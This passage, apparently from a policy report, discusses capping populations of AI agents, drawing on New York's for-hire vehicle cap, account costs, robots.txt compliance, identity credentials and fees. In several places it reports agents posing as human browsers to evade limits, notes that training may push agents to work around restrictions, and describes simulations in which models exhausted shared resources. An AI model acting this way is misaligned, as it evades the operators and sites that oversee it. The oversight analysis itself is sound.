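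They assume that extra agents reduce the chance of failure, with diminishing returns. If a test group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀, a group of N agents succeeds with probability

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

where β measures how much collaboration helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035, which gives a critical size of about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would conclude that the group was dying out, although 500 copies of the same agent could multiply.

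The formula is too sensitive to its inputs to provide a ceiling yet. If the test group succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, the critical size would fall to 244. If β were twice as high, it would be 86. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and do not claim that any current population is near the threshold. They also assume that a large group loses the same fraction of its members as a small one. If defenders notice large groups more easily, the threshold could be higher or might not exist.

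Their objection to relying on small tests is still persuasive. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks only cover groups of up to 16. Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which a laboratory enlarges a group in steps under controlled conditions, measures how the group's abilities grow, and keeps deployments below the estimated threshold.

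### Sharing out the places

Suppose a city has 40 places and five companies each want 20. If it allocates them first come, first served, the two fastest companies take all 40. That does little harm when a place lasts only minutes, as with drone flights in Europe's U-space, because the next chance comes soon. But if licences are permanent, a company that applies a day late could be shut out for years.

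New York had such a rush after a court ordered the city, on 8 November 2023, to stop taking applications for new electric-vehicle licences after 9 a.m. on 13 November. Thousands arrived in the days between. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Implementation and impact of the Green Rides EV for-hire vehicle license program* (2024), a summary of a council hearing, the city received about 9,700 applications and issued some 8,100 licences, 93% of them to individual drivers. Software companies could submit that many applications in seconds, so speed would be a worse way to choose among them.

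Equal quotas would give each of the five companies eight places. This keeps five competitors in the market, which matters if the city is worried about collusion. But a company that can use only three places wastes five, and the city has to shrink everyone's quota when a sixth company arrives. A company can also split in two to claim a second share.

In an auction, places go to whoever will pay the most, and the city keeps the money. But the highest bidder may be the one that expects to charge customers the most. A monopoly earns more than several competitors would combined, so a company that hopes to control the market can afford to buy every place. An auction of places for pricing agents therefore needs a limit on how many places one bidder can win.

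A lottery gives newcomers the same chance as established companies and costs little to run, but it rewards anyone who can enter many times. A company holding 60 of 100 tickets would expect to win 24 of the 40 places, so the organiser must be able to detect multiple accounts. If winners can sell their places, they keep money that an auction would have raised for the city.

Awarding places by safety record gives companies a reason to improve, but a new company has no record, and a company with few vehicles may have been lucky. Using test results instead avoids part of this problem. The city could treat its 40 places as recovery capacity and divide them equally, eight to each company. A company whose cars always needed a crew after a test failure could then run eight cars, while one whose cars cleared themselves in three out of four failures could run 32.

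### New York's cap on for-hire vehicles

New York mostly used a sixth method, letting existing licence holders keep their places. The New York City Council's *L.L. 2018/147* (2018) stopped new licences for 12 months but required the city to keep renewing existing ones. It exempted wheelchair-accessible vehicles and drivers who had already signed a lease of at least two years with an agreement to buy the car. The city has extended the pause ever since.

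#### Entry

Despite the cap, the fleet grew by another 5,000 vehicles up to June 2019, mostly because people had applied before the pause began. It then shrank as owners let licences lapse.

| Date | Licensed for-hire vehicles |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | 120,126 |
| February 2021 | 100,800 |
| February 2023 | 99,328 |
| February 2024 | 107,636 |
| February 2026 | 103,618 |

The pandemic explains much of the fall to 2021, and the new electric-vehicle licences explain the later rise. The licence total also overstates the number of cars in use. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2023 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2023) found that 20,843 licensed vehicles, about a fifth of the total, made no trips that January. Their owners could have put them back into service without a new licence, so the number of cars on the road could have risen sharply without any change to the cap.

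#### Permit value

Scarce licences became valuable to the people who already held them. Parrott (2024), in *Revised TLC HV-FHV Minimum Pay Standard Expense Model*, describes a "registration rent", the part of a rental payment that covers the use of the licence rather than the car. Some large rental companies' contracts listed it as $175 a week, or $9,100 a year, about a third of the total fee. Some of the cars were more than four years old and had over 100,000 miles on them. Parrott did not estimate the average, and these fees may not be typical.

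Renting a petrol or hybrid car cost drivers 31% more than owning one, partly because of sales tax and more expensive insurance. In a small follow-up survey, more than three-quarters of renting drivers said renting was the only way they could get this work. Fifty businesses, each with at least 47 vehicles, held 59% of the cars registered to businesses. Auctioning limited-term licences would have sent some of the economic rent from registrations to the city instead.

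Drivers' groups disagreed about the remedy. amNY reported that the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funded, wanted to cap driver licences instead of vehicle licences. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance wanted to keep the vehicle cap and limit rents to $350 a week. Capping driver licences would have removed the advantage of owning a fleet, but existing drivers would still have had an advantage over newcomers.

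#### Waiting times

Passengers noticed little change at first. Between August 2019 and February 2020, daily trips with the large ride-hailing companies rose by 15% while average waits fell by 11%, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2021 FHV License Review Report and Determination* (2021). Trips also grew in every borough outside Manhattan, although the 2019 forecast had expected longer waits in those boroughs. The most likely explanation is that drivers had been spending over 40% of their working time without a passenger, so the same cars could carry more people.

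#### Congestion

There is little evidence that the cap made traffic faster. The 2021 review found no sign that congestion had declined before the pandemic. *Ridesourcing regulation and traffic speeds* (Wang, Du and Lee, 2024) studied a separate freeze on driver applications in April 2019. Street speeds rose immediately afterwards, but the improvement appears to have been temporary.

Adding cars can slow traffic. Mangrum and Molnar (2020), in *The marginal congestion of a taxi in New York City*, estimate that local speeds fell by 8% to 9% after the city partly deregulated taxi licences. Removing rides may not speed traffic up again. NYU Tandon's *NYC's ride-hailing fee failed to ease Manhattan traffic* reports that a surcharge introduced in 2019 cut taxi and ride-hailing trips in Manhattan by 11% without reducing congestion. Other vehicles may have taken the space. Later data can't settle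 the question, because the city began charging vehicles to enter central Manhattan in January 2025.

### Changing the ceiling

New York's taxi commission at first reviewed its cap every six months and now reviews it every year. Its rules require it to consider congestion, drivers' pay, lapsed licences, service outside Manhattan, and the demand for electric vehicles and chargers. Publishing this list makes it harder for a regulator to change the cap merely because an operator complains. But the rules set no thresholds for changing the cap, so companies cannot predict the outcome of a review.

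A yearly review would be too slow for software agents. Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to re-estimate the critical population for each new generation of models, because it could be smaller for more capable agents. Simulations before deployment are not enough, since Reid and colleagues find a wide gap between simplified tests of multi-agent systems and how those systems behave in use. A regulator could raise the ceiling in steps, say from 40 to 50 and then to 60, and measure recovery times at each step.

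#### Automatic triggers

Some changes cannot wait for a review. The Cooperative AI Foundation calls for automated containment that can respond as fast as the agents act. The forum in the example could stop admitting agents whenever its moderators' backlog passed two hours, and resume only once it had stayed below half an hour for a day. The two thresholds prevent the forum from opening and closing every few minutes when the backlog hovers around one value.

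The rule should also specify what happens to agents already at work. If the forum's ceiling fell from 65 to 50, cutting off 15 agents at once could leave payments or edits half finished. The forum can usually let them finish their tasks and not replace them. It should reserve immediate shutdown for agents that are doing damage. A city that lowers its ceiling should have robots leave the road safely before they stop.

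#### Exemptions

An exempt category can grow until it undermines the cap. In 2019 New York exempted electric vehicles, expecting too few of them to matter. It closed the exemption in 2021, offered 1,000 electric licences in March 2023, and reopened applications without a limit that October. The court order came within weeks, but the total fleet still grew by about 8,300 vehicles in a year. The exemption for wheelchair-accessible vehicles has had a more useful effect. Accessible vehicles received 1,206 of the 1,241 new licences issued in the year to January 2026, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026). Because the cap makes ordinary licences scarce, the exemption encourages newcomers to buy accessible vehicles, which the city wants more of.

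A city with 40 places could reserve four of them for emergency or research use instead of granting exemptions above the limit. A stopped robot carrying medicine blocks the street as much as any other, and the same crews have to move it. The reserved places should expire after a set time so that a research project does not become a permanent service. Researchers who need a larger group can work where a failure would affect few people, as the proposed US drone rules require for test flights without a fleet limit.

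#### Signs that the ceiling is wrong

A ceiling is probably too high if crews miss the agreed recovery time, overload recurs at busy hours, or a drill shows that more agents fail together than the designer assumed. It may be too low if applicants queue while capacity goes unused, or if operators give each permitted agent much more work. A high permit price shows that places are scarce, but it is weaker evidence that the ceiling is too low, because holders may be keeping some places idle, as many did in New York. Taking back places unused for six months would help distinguish hoarding from a real shortage.

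New York's ceiling may be becoming too low, judging by the city's own figures. Average waits for the large ride-hailing companies rose from 4.25 minutes in January 2024 to 4.8 in January 2025 and 5.4 in January 2026. Those companies made about 8% more trips in December 2025 than in December 2023, while the licensed fleet shrank by about 4% between the 2024 and 2026 reviews. The commission decided in 2026 that the city did not need more licences, because waits were still within the range of 4.5 to 6.6 minutes seen since 2018. It could test that judgement by releasing a few hundred licences in the boroughs with the longest waits and comparing waits there with those in the other boroughs. The 2018 law allowed such releases during the original pause.

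## Enforcing a cap online

A website's staff see only requests and have to infer how many agents sent them, whereas a town can count the delivery robots on its pavements. An agent's operator can start another copy in seconds, and the site may be unable to distinguish it from the original or from a person. Most sites therefore limit what each account can do, but how well this works depends on how difficult or expensive it is to open another account.

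### What another account costs

Many websites send new users a code by text message, so that each account needs its own phone number. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that services sell throwaway numbers for this purpose, typically for less than 30 US cents. The first three prices below are averages from The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), and the last two rows are invented for comparison.

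| What each account requires | Cost of one | Cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone code, X | $0.10 | $100 |
| Phone code, Amazon | $0.12 | $120 |
| Phone code, WhatsApp | $1.02 | $1,020 |
| Subscription | $20 a month | $20,000 a month |
| Deposit, lost if the site bans the account | $100 | $100,000 |

Suppose that a marketplace allows one agent per account and that an extra agent earns its operator 50 cents a day. An account that costs 12 cents pays for itself in about six hours. Opening more accounts is profitable whenever

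cost of an account < daily earnings × days until the site closes it

If the site takes ten days to find and close a duplicate account, accounts would have to cost more than $5 to deter the operator. If it takes one day, 50 cents is enough. A $5 fee is a small burden for an honest user, who pays it once, but an operator with 1,000 duplicates would pay $5,000 every ten days.

Governments can also affect the price. University of Cambridge researchers who track this trade find that verifying a fake account is almost as cheap in the US and the UK as in Russia. It costs more in Japan and Australia because SIM cards are more expensive there and rules require photo ID.

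Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. An authority that certifies identities could stop them, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that it would have to ensure each participant has exactly one identity, which is difficult.

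### How much traffic comes from bots

*Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026, according to the network company Cloudflare. Bots made only 35.5% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cloudflare data in *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (TechnologyChecker, 2026). A likely reason for the gap is that a person's browser also loads each page's images and scripts, which many crawlers skip. *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise* (Ticong, 2026) reports that bots made up 53% of the traffic the security company Thales observed in 2025.

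AI systems account for only part of this traffic. Digiday cites figures from TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and paywalls to publishers. The sites TollBit monitors had one AI visit for every 31 human visits in the last quarter of 2025, up from one for every 50 in the second quarter. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew almost eightyfold in a year, according to HUMAN Security, but crawlers that collect training data still produced two-thirds of AI traffic. None of these figures shows how many agents were running.

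### Today's controls

#### robots.txt

A robots.txt file is a public text file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should not visit, but a crawler can ignore it. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, a company that sells web scraping, finds that 12.7% of top sites name AI crawlers in a robots.txt rule and another 27.2% bar all bots.

Compliance with robots.txt appears to have worsened in 2025. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests violated it in the second quarter, up from 3.3% earlier. By the fourth quarter, TollBit's figure was 30%. PPC Land (2026) describes a different TollBit measure for the first half of 2026, in which about 15% of the AI agents that fetch single pages for users reached pages that European sites had placed off limits. This is a share of agents, not requests, so the lower figure does not show that compliance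 improved.

Some of these breaches reflect a disagreement about what the file covers. OpenAI and Perplexity argue that robots.txt may not apply when a user has asked for the page, and Google takes a similar view in its documentation. Anthropic says all its bots obey the file. TollBit counts every request to a forbidden page as a breach, whatever the operator's policy. It can't attribute requests from bots that pass as people, so the true number of breaches could be higher.

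#### Rate limits and CAPTCHAs

A website's rate limit works like an exchange's message throttle. It often applies to an internet address, which doesn't reliably identify a person or an agent. Thousands of people may share one address through a VPN (a service that hides a user's own address), while a bot operator can spread requests over many addresses. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, argues that a rate limit works only if the site ties it to something scarce, such as a paid subscription.

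CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, but Mozilla says bots now solve them faster and more reliably than people do. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would show only that a person was present at the start, and that person could then hand the session to an agent. Sites also use software that looks for bot-like behaviour, but Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic.

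#### Paid access and blocking

Cloudflare launched a marketplace in July 2025 that lets websites charge crawlers for each page. The site answers a crawler's request with a price and sends the page only if the crawler agrees to pay. An operator saves nothing by splitting the work among more agents, since 1,000 agents that fetch ten pages each pay the same in total as one agent that fetches 10,000, but it can avoid the charge if its crawlers pass for human visitors.

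There is little public evidence of how many crawlers pay. Hits on TollBit's paywall rose by about 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025, but a hit shows only that a bot reached the paywall. PPC Land reports that in July 2026 Cloudflare began moving from per-page charges to payments when an AI system uses a publisher's content in an answer. That may pay publishers better, but it no longer charges crawlers for each extra request.

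Cloudflare can also refuse requests. Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September 2026 websites new to Cloudflare would block AI agents and training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements. This default amounts to a cap of zero on those pages for the bots Cloudflare recognises, but site owners can change it.

#### Wikipedia's rules for bots

The English Wikipedia requires approval for bots that edit its articles. The operator describes the task to a group of volunteers, usually runs a trial, and receives a separate account that marks the bot's edits as automated. The bot should edit about once every ten seconds, or once every five seconds if the work is urgent. Wikipedia sets no fixed limit on the number of bots, but the volunteers can refuse one that isn't needed, and administrators can block one that misbehaves. In March 2026, administrators blocked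 an AI agent that had written articles without approval.

These rules can be enforced because every edit is public and tied to an account. Bots that only read pages are harder to control. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cites a figure that bots make up about 35% of traffic to Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia. In 2025 the foundation discovered that bots built to avoid detection accounted for much of that spring's apparent rise in human readers.

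### A legal limit on ticket buyers

Ticket sellers often limit how many tickets each person can buy for a concert. The US BOTS Act of 2016 made it illegal to bypass the technical controls that enforce such limits, or to sell tickets obtained that way if the seller took part in the bypass or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce the act.

The commission brought its first cases in January 2021, more than four years after the law passed. It said three New York ticket brokers had used software and accounts in the names of relatives, friends and invented people to buy more than 150,000 tickets. The settlements imposed $31 million in penalties, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million, or about $25 a ticket, because they could not afford the rest. If the commission caught one such broker in 20, the expected penalty would be just over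 a dollar a ticket.

In August 2025 the commission sued another broker, Key Investment Group. It alleged that the company had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six per buyer. The 49 accounts could have bought 294 tickets without any exceeding the limit. The seller could have detected the breach only by working out that the same buyer controlled the accounts.

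A month later the commission and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that they knowingly let brokers exceed the limits. According to the complaint, an internal review found that five brokers had 6,345 accounts between them. Ticketmaster also earns fees when brokers resell tickets, so it had less reason to enforce the limits. Whether or not the allegations are true, the same conflict of interest could arise on any marketplace that earns a fee from every agent's sales.

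The cases show that a legal limit lets authorities punish large and persistent offenders. The law's deterrent effect on brokers is unknown because nobody knows how many would have cheated without it.

### Two papers a month

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them. On 1 October 2026 it limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the reason. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and these had led to nearly 9,000 support requests. AI tools had removed the practical limit on how fast one person could write papers. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

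The limit applies to all subjects combined and includes rejected papers, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026). A paper counts only against the person who submits it. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to avoid the limit by having their members take turns submitting.

In October, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This could happen even if everyone obeyed the rule, because the total also depends on how many people submit:

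total submissions = number of submitters × average submissions per person

Suppose that 30,000 people submit one paper each and 1,000 people submit ten each, for a total of 40,000. A limit of two papers per person reduces the total to 32,000. If 10,000 newcomers then submit one paper each, the total rises to 42,000. Similarly, a cap on agents per person doesn't limit the total number of agents, because more people can start running them.

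One month is weak evidence that the limit failed. Submissions rose 4% from September to October 2026, but October is a day longer, and submissions per day rose by only 1%. Submissions also tend to rise in October. In 2024 they rose by about 17%, from 20,569 in September to about 24,000 in October. The limit may therefore have slowed the growth in 2026, although other causes could explain the difference. arXiv announced the rule on the day it took effect, so some authors may also have needed time to adjust.

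Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many weak papers and take up too much of the moderators' time. The time moderators now spend on those authors' papers and how long everyone else waits would therefore be better tests of the limit than the total. arXiv also has some protection against duplicate accounts, because since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, which is harder to obtain in bulk than a phone number.

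### Ways of counting agents

#### Signed identity

An operator can give its agents a signature that others cannot forge. The operator publishes a public key under its own web address, and its agents sign each request with the matching private key. The website then uses the public key to check the signature. Cloudflare presents this method as suited to crawlers whose operators want to identify them and prevent impersonation.

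A signature shows whose agent has arrived but not how many agents the operator is running, because 1,000 copies can share one key. Signatures therefore suit a rate limit per operator better than a cap on agents. An operator can also register several web addresses for a few dollars each, so the site needs a reason to trust the name behind the signature.

Cloudflare tries to give operators a reason to protect their reputations by reserving "Verified" status for those that are honest about what their bots do and don't abuse their access. Lee and Becker warn that an operator could lose trusted status across the more than 20% of web domains that use Cloudflare. A well-known company would probably not risk that for a few extra agents. Lee and Becker also propose a label that names the operator when a request passes through another company's platform, since one platform may run agents for thousands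 of customers.

#### Registers

A register lists agents and the people or companies responsible for them. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) supports IDs for AI agents, partly so that users and auditors can trace an action to an agent and the person it acts for. *Governance & Regulation*, an online survey of the field, describes a proposal for a global register that would also classify agents by risk. Cloudflare already has a private database of known bots, but it records kinds of bots, not the copies running at a given moment.

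Registering every copy would be impractical when some exist for only milliseconds. A website could instead issue a fixed number of short-lived passes. The forum in the earlier example, with room for 65 agents, could issue 65 passes, each expiring after a minute unless the agent renews it. An operator might share one pass among ten agents, so the forum would also limit each pass to two requests a second. Traffic from agents with passes could then never exceed 130 requests a second, however many agents shared them. The forum would still have to detect agents that avoid needing a pass by posing as human visitors.

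#### Proof of one person per account

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account on the same service. A service can check government ID, scan a face or an iris, or ask existing members to vouch for new ones. Any of these makes a duplicate account much more expensive to create than verification by text message does. However, people can sell or lend their accounts, and a strict ID check excludes people without documents.

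This method counts people, so the site still needs a limit on agents per person. Such a limit would have had a large effect on Moltbook, where people ran dozens of agents each on average, but it would have less effect on a service with a hundred million genuine users.

#### The privacy objection

Identity checks also let websites track people. According to Mozilla, sites that struggle to recognise bots already ask visitors for an email address or tell them to turn off their VPN. Some technology companies have proposed using a device's hardware to verify its user, but Mozilla objects that this would give device makers control over which software can use the web. Signed identity poses a similar risk to new AI companies, because a site that can recognise every operator can block a competitor.

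One reply is that a website can enforce a limit without knowing who someone is. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes such a system for agents. Mozilla, Cloudflare and others began sketching a broader design in May 2026, which works in three steps:

1. A company that already knows the user, such as one that sells them a subscription, issues an endorsement.
2. The user's browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential from the website, or from a service acting for it. The credential contains a hidden counter.
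3. At each visit, the browser proves that the counter is within the limit. The site can raise or lower the counter without learning its exact value or linking the visit to earlier ones.

An agent could carry its user's credential. If 50 copies had to share that credential, they would also share one person's allowance, so the user would gain nothing by making more copies.

In Rescorla and Barnes's version for bots, this privacy means that a site cannot use the credentials to block a particular bot or audit its behaviour. They acknowledge that if registration is cheap and the checks are weak, one bot can obtain several credentials, which brings back the original problem. Both designs are at an early stage and still need a thorough security analysis.

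Anonymous credentials work well for preventing overload, because a site needs to know only how much each visitor uses. They are poorly suited to preventing collusion or common shocks, since a regulator would need to know who owns the agents or which model they run on. The company that issues the endorsements could keep those records and limit each owner's total, but the regulator would have to trust or inspect that company.

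### Whether agents identify themselves

Most agents in use do not clearly identify themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) examined 30 leading agents and found no documentation that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI. Only seven had published the stable names and internet addresses that a website needs to recognise them. Six used browser names and addresses that made them look like ordinary visitors.

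Courts have begun to consider whether an agent must identify itself. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose AI agent can shop for its user. Amazon said the agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts for the time being, but an appeals court paused the order later that month.

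An older case deals more directly with the number of agents. In 2000 a court barred Bidder's Edge, a site that compared online auctions, from crawling eBay without permission. Its crawler made up to 100,000 requests a day, only about 1.5% of eBay's traffic. The judge reasoned that if eBay had to accept this crawler, others would follow, and together they could overload the site. Courts may therefore let a website exclude one agent because of the harm that many like it would do.

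### Who could enforce a cap

| Enforcer | What it can count | Open-weight models | Foreign operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Accounts and requests on its own site | Can refuse them entry | Can refuse them entry |
| Model provider | Customers' use of its own service | No control over copies that others run | Can refuse them, but they can switch provider |
| Cloud provider | Rented machines and who pays for them | Can shut down machines it knows are running them | Only those that rent from it |
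| State | Whatever companies must report | Can punish operators it can find | Little reach without other countries' help |

The website is usually the best place to apply a cap, because every agent has to pass through it. It can block an agent regardless of the agent's model or where its operator lives. But it may fail to detect an agent or to link related accounts.

A model provider knows which account is paying and how many requests that account is making at once. But it may not know which market the agents are working in, and a customer with a limit of 100 agents at each of three providers could run 300. Even these limits don't apply to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, because the developer can't see or stop the copies on other people's computers.

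Cloud providers could help enforce a cap on agents that use open-weight models, since large fleets need a lot of computing power and many operators rent it. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. That would help to trace an operator, but a rented machine might run one agent, a thousand, or none. To find out, the provider would have to inspect its customers' work, which raises another privacy problem. Checks by cloud providers would also miss small models running on home computers.

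The state can require the others to act and punish those who lie, but it has difficulty enforcing its rules across borders. *Governance & Regulation* gives the example of a user in Germany who instructs an American company's agent to use a tool hosted in France. The agent's action harms a business in Japan, and it is unclear which country's rules apply or who would enforce them.

A state can partly avoid this problem by regulating the websites within its reach. It could require large marketplaces to refuse agents without a verified operator, cap the number of agents per operator, and keep records that an inspector can check. A foreign company would then have to identify itself to do business on those marketplaces. The state would also have to audit the marketplaces, given its allegations about Ticketmaster, and offer a cheap way to register so that the rule doesn't exclude small operators.

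## When another instrument works better than a cap

A cap limits how many agents can do harm at once but leaves the cause of the harm in place. Other instruments act more directly on the cause. A regulator can limit dependence on one model, require staggered software updates, restrict what each agent may do, pause activity automatically or charge a fee. The case for a cap over these instruments is strongest when harm rises steeply with each extra agent, or when nobody yet knows what is going wrong.

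### Share limits

A share limit reduces the damage from a common shock. If at most 40% of 1,000 agents may run on one model, a bad update to that model stops at most 400. A total cap of 400 agents would give the same protection, but it would also remove 600 agents.

A share limit can lead operators to use a less reliable model. Suppose model A fails on 1% of days and model B on 3%. Moving half of a fleet from A to B doubles the average share of agents out of service, from 1% to 2%. But if the two models fail independently, the whole fleet is down on 0.03% of days instead of 1%. An ambulance service would probably accept the higher average to make total outages rarer, while a company that loses the same amount from each stopped agent would not.

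The main weakness of a share limit is that it is hard to check. An operator may not know which model runs a service it buys, and Reid and colleagues warn that on the open internet no organisation can verify how many agents rely on the same model. Different models can also run in the same data centre or make the same errors. When a popular model reaches its limit, someone has to decide which operators must switch. A more practical rule might require each large operator to show that it can move its agents to a second model within an hour.

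The UK has chosen to supervise important suppliers without limiting their market share. Under a regime for "critical third parties", the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system. Reed and colleagues explain that a designated company must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with disruption and rehearse its response to incidents. Writing in July 2026, they expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of the year. Supervision may make a failure less likely, but it doesn't reduce the number of agents that would stop if one happened. Reed and colleagues add that foreign governments may object to British rules for their companies, and that regulators may lack the expertise to spot risks in the information they collect.

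### Staggered updates

Cloudflare's network failed for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025. A second failure, on 5 December, affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025). InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"* (2026) reports that both failures followed configuration changes that reached the whole network almost instantly.

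A staggered update reaches a few machines first. An operator with 1,000 delivery robots could update ten, extend the update to 100 after an hour, and update the rest an hour later. A fault that appears within an hour would then stop ten robots, rather than the 500 it would stop under a cap of 500 with no staggering. Cloudflare has since finished a programme that includes safer configuration changes, and says the work would have prevented both outages. This is the company's own judgement, but it is plausible because the changes had spread before anyone could notice the fault.

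Staggering does not catch faults that take longer to appear than the operator waits between stages. It also delays urgent repairs. If the robot operator waited a day after each stage, 99% of its robots would lack a security fix on the first day and 90% on the second. For urgent fixes, the operator could cut the waits to a few minutes and still test the update on ten robots. Staggering does not protect against shared failures with other causes, such as a power cut.

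### Limits on authority

An authority limit restricts what an agent can do, for example by limiting its tools or spending, or by requiring a person's approval for some actions. It reduces the damage from a mistake or an attack. It can also slow contagion, since a hijacked agent that cannot send messages cannot use them to spread a fault.

After the Hugging Face break-in, the Common Dreams opinion article *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026) called for enforceable limits of this kind. Reed and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards is not enough and that operators need technical restrictions. They also warn that training may encourage agents to find ways around these restrictions. A payment system that rejects any purchase above $500 is therefore safer than an instruction not to make one.

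Even a technical limit can fail if the agent relies on old permissions. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the figure during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again just before the purchase would have prevented this.

The largest possible loss is the number of agents multiplied by what each can spend. With 1,000 agents and a limit of $500 each, that is $500,000. If operators limit only each agent's authority, the total grows as they add agents, so they also need an overall budget.

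Tight limits on an agent's authority make it less useful. Reid and colleagues consider these limits well suited to straightforward work like processing claims, but an agent under them cannot serve as a general assistant. Authority limits also do little to prevent overload, because thousands of agents can overwhelm a website just by reading pages they are allowed to read.

### Usage limits and automatic pauses

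Reid and colleagues' Australian framework, published in August 2026, combines usage limits with automatic pauses for organisations whose agents share a resource. The organisations would agree to build usage limits into their agents' permissions or to tell the agents explicitly to preserve the resource. The platform could also ration the resource or charge for it. If total use still crossed a threshold, the platform would first slow the agents, then pause the whole system if necessary.

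The forum from the earlier example shows how this could work. Its servers can answer 600 requests a second, and at the busiest time people need 350 and agents 130. The forum could halve the agents' allowance whenever total demand passed 500, and pause all agents at 570. If human demand jumped to 450, halving the allowance would keep the total at 515 instead of 580, so the forum would not have to pause any agents. Unlike a lower cap, this rule would not restrict operators' agents on quiet days.

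The framework's evidence comes partly from GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of language models share a fishery, a pasture or an environment they can pollute. With neutral instructions, the models quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although they could have sustained it. Reid and colleagues also cite studies of human communities that preserved shared resources through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increased with repeated violations. This is reasonable evidence that agents can overuse a resource and that quotas can work for people, but none of this research tested whether usage limits or tiered pauses work on large groups of deployed agents.

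Reid and colleagues want platforms to hide the thresholds so that agents cannot exploit them, for instance by rushing to use a resource just before a pause. But honest operators cannot plan for a threshold they don't know. A platform could publish a range, such as 80% to 90% of capacity, and pick a threshold within it at random each day.

Automatic pauses act only after trouble has started, and a badly chosen threshold will stop harmless activity or miss harmful activity. Pausing physical machines can also be dangerous. A rule that stopped every robotaxi in place would repeat the Wuhan stoppage, so a city would first need to know that the cars could pull over.

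### Fees and Weitzman's condition

A fee makes operators pay for the capacity their agents use, which discourages low-value activity. A fee per action usually limits overload better than a fee per agent, because an operator charged per agent can pay less by giving more work to fewer agents.

The fee also has to rise and fall with the harm. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI by the token, a small piece of text that a model produces. It argues that a tax on computing power would fall as models became more efficient, even if they displaced just as much human work. But a token tax would protect a website poorly, because an agent can send thousands of requests while producing very little text.

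The main weakness of a fee is that the regulator must guess how many agents will remain. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when this matters in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator with perfect information could get the same result from a fee or a cap, but real regulators do not know exactly what operators lose by giving up agents. A cap therefore fixes the number of agents at an uncertain cost to operators, while a fee limits the cost per agent.

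Weitzman's condition compares two slopes. Marginal cost is what operators lose when they remove one more agent, and it rises because they remove the least valuable agents first. Marginal harm is the harm that one more agent does. A cap works better when marginal harm rises more steeply than marginal cost. The expected advantage of a fee over a cap is

s² × (c − h)/(2c²)

where s is the typical size of the regulator's error about marginal cost, c is the rise in marginal cost with each further agent removed, and h is the rise in marginal harm with each agent added. A negative result favours the cap.

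#### A busy website and a quiet one

Suppose a website estimates that 900 agents is the best number. At 900, one more agent would each day earn its operator $10 and do $10 of harm. Each further agent removed is worth one cent more than the last, so c is 0.01. The site's estimate of what agents earn may be $1 too high or too low, so s is 1. The site can either charge $10 a day per agent or cap the number at 900.

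In the first case, the site can handle only about 1,000 agents, and each additional agent raises marginal harm by five cents. In the second, it can handle 10,000. Each agent still costs about $10 a day to serve and supervise, but that figure rises by only a tenth of a cent with each additional agent.

| | Near capacity | Far below capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Best number if agents earn $1 less or $1 more than expected | 883 or 917 | 809 or 991 |
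| Number under the fee | 800 or 1,000 | 800 or 1,000 |
| Number under the cap | 900 | 900 |
| Daily loss under the fee, compared with the best number | $208 | $0.45 |
| Daily loss under the cap, compared with the best number | $8 | $45 |

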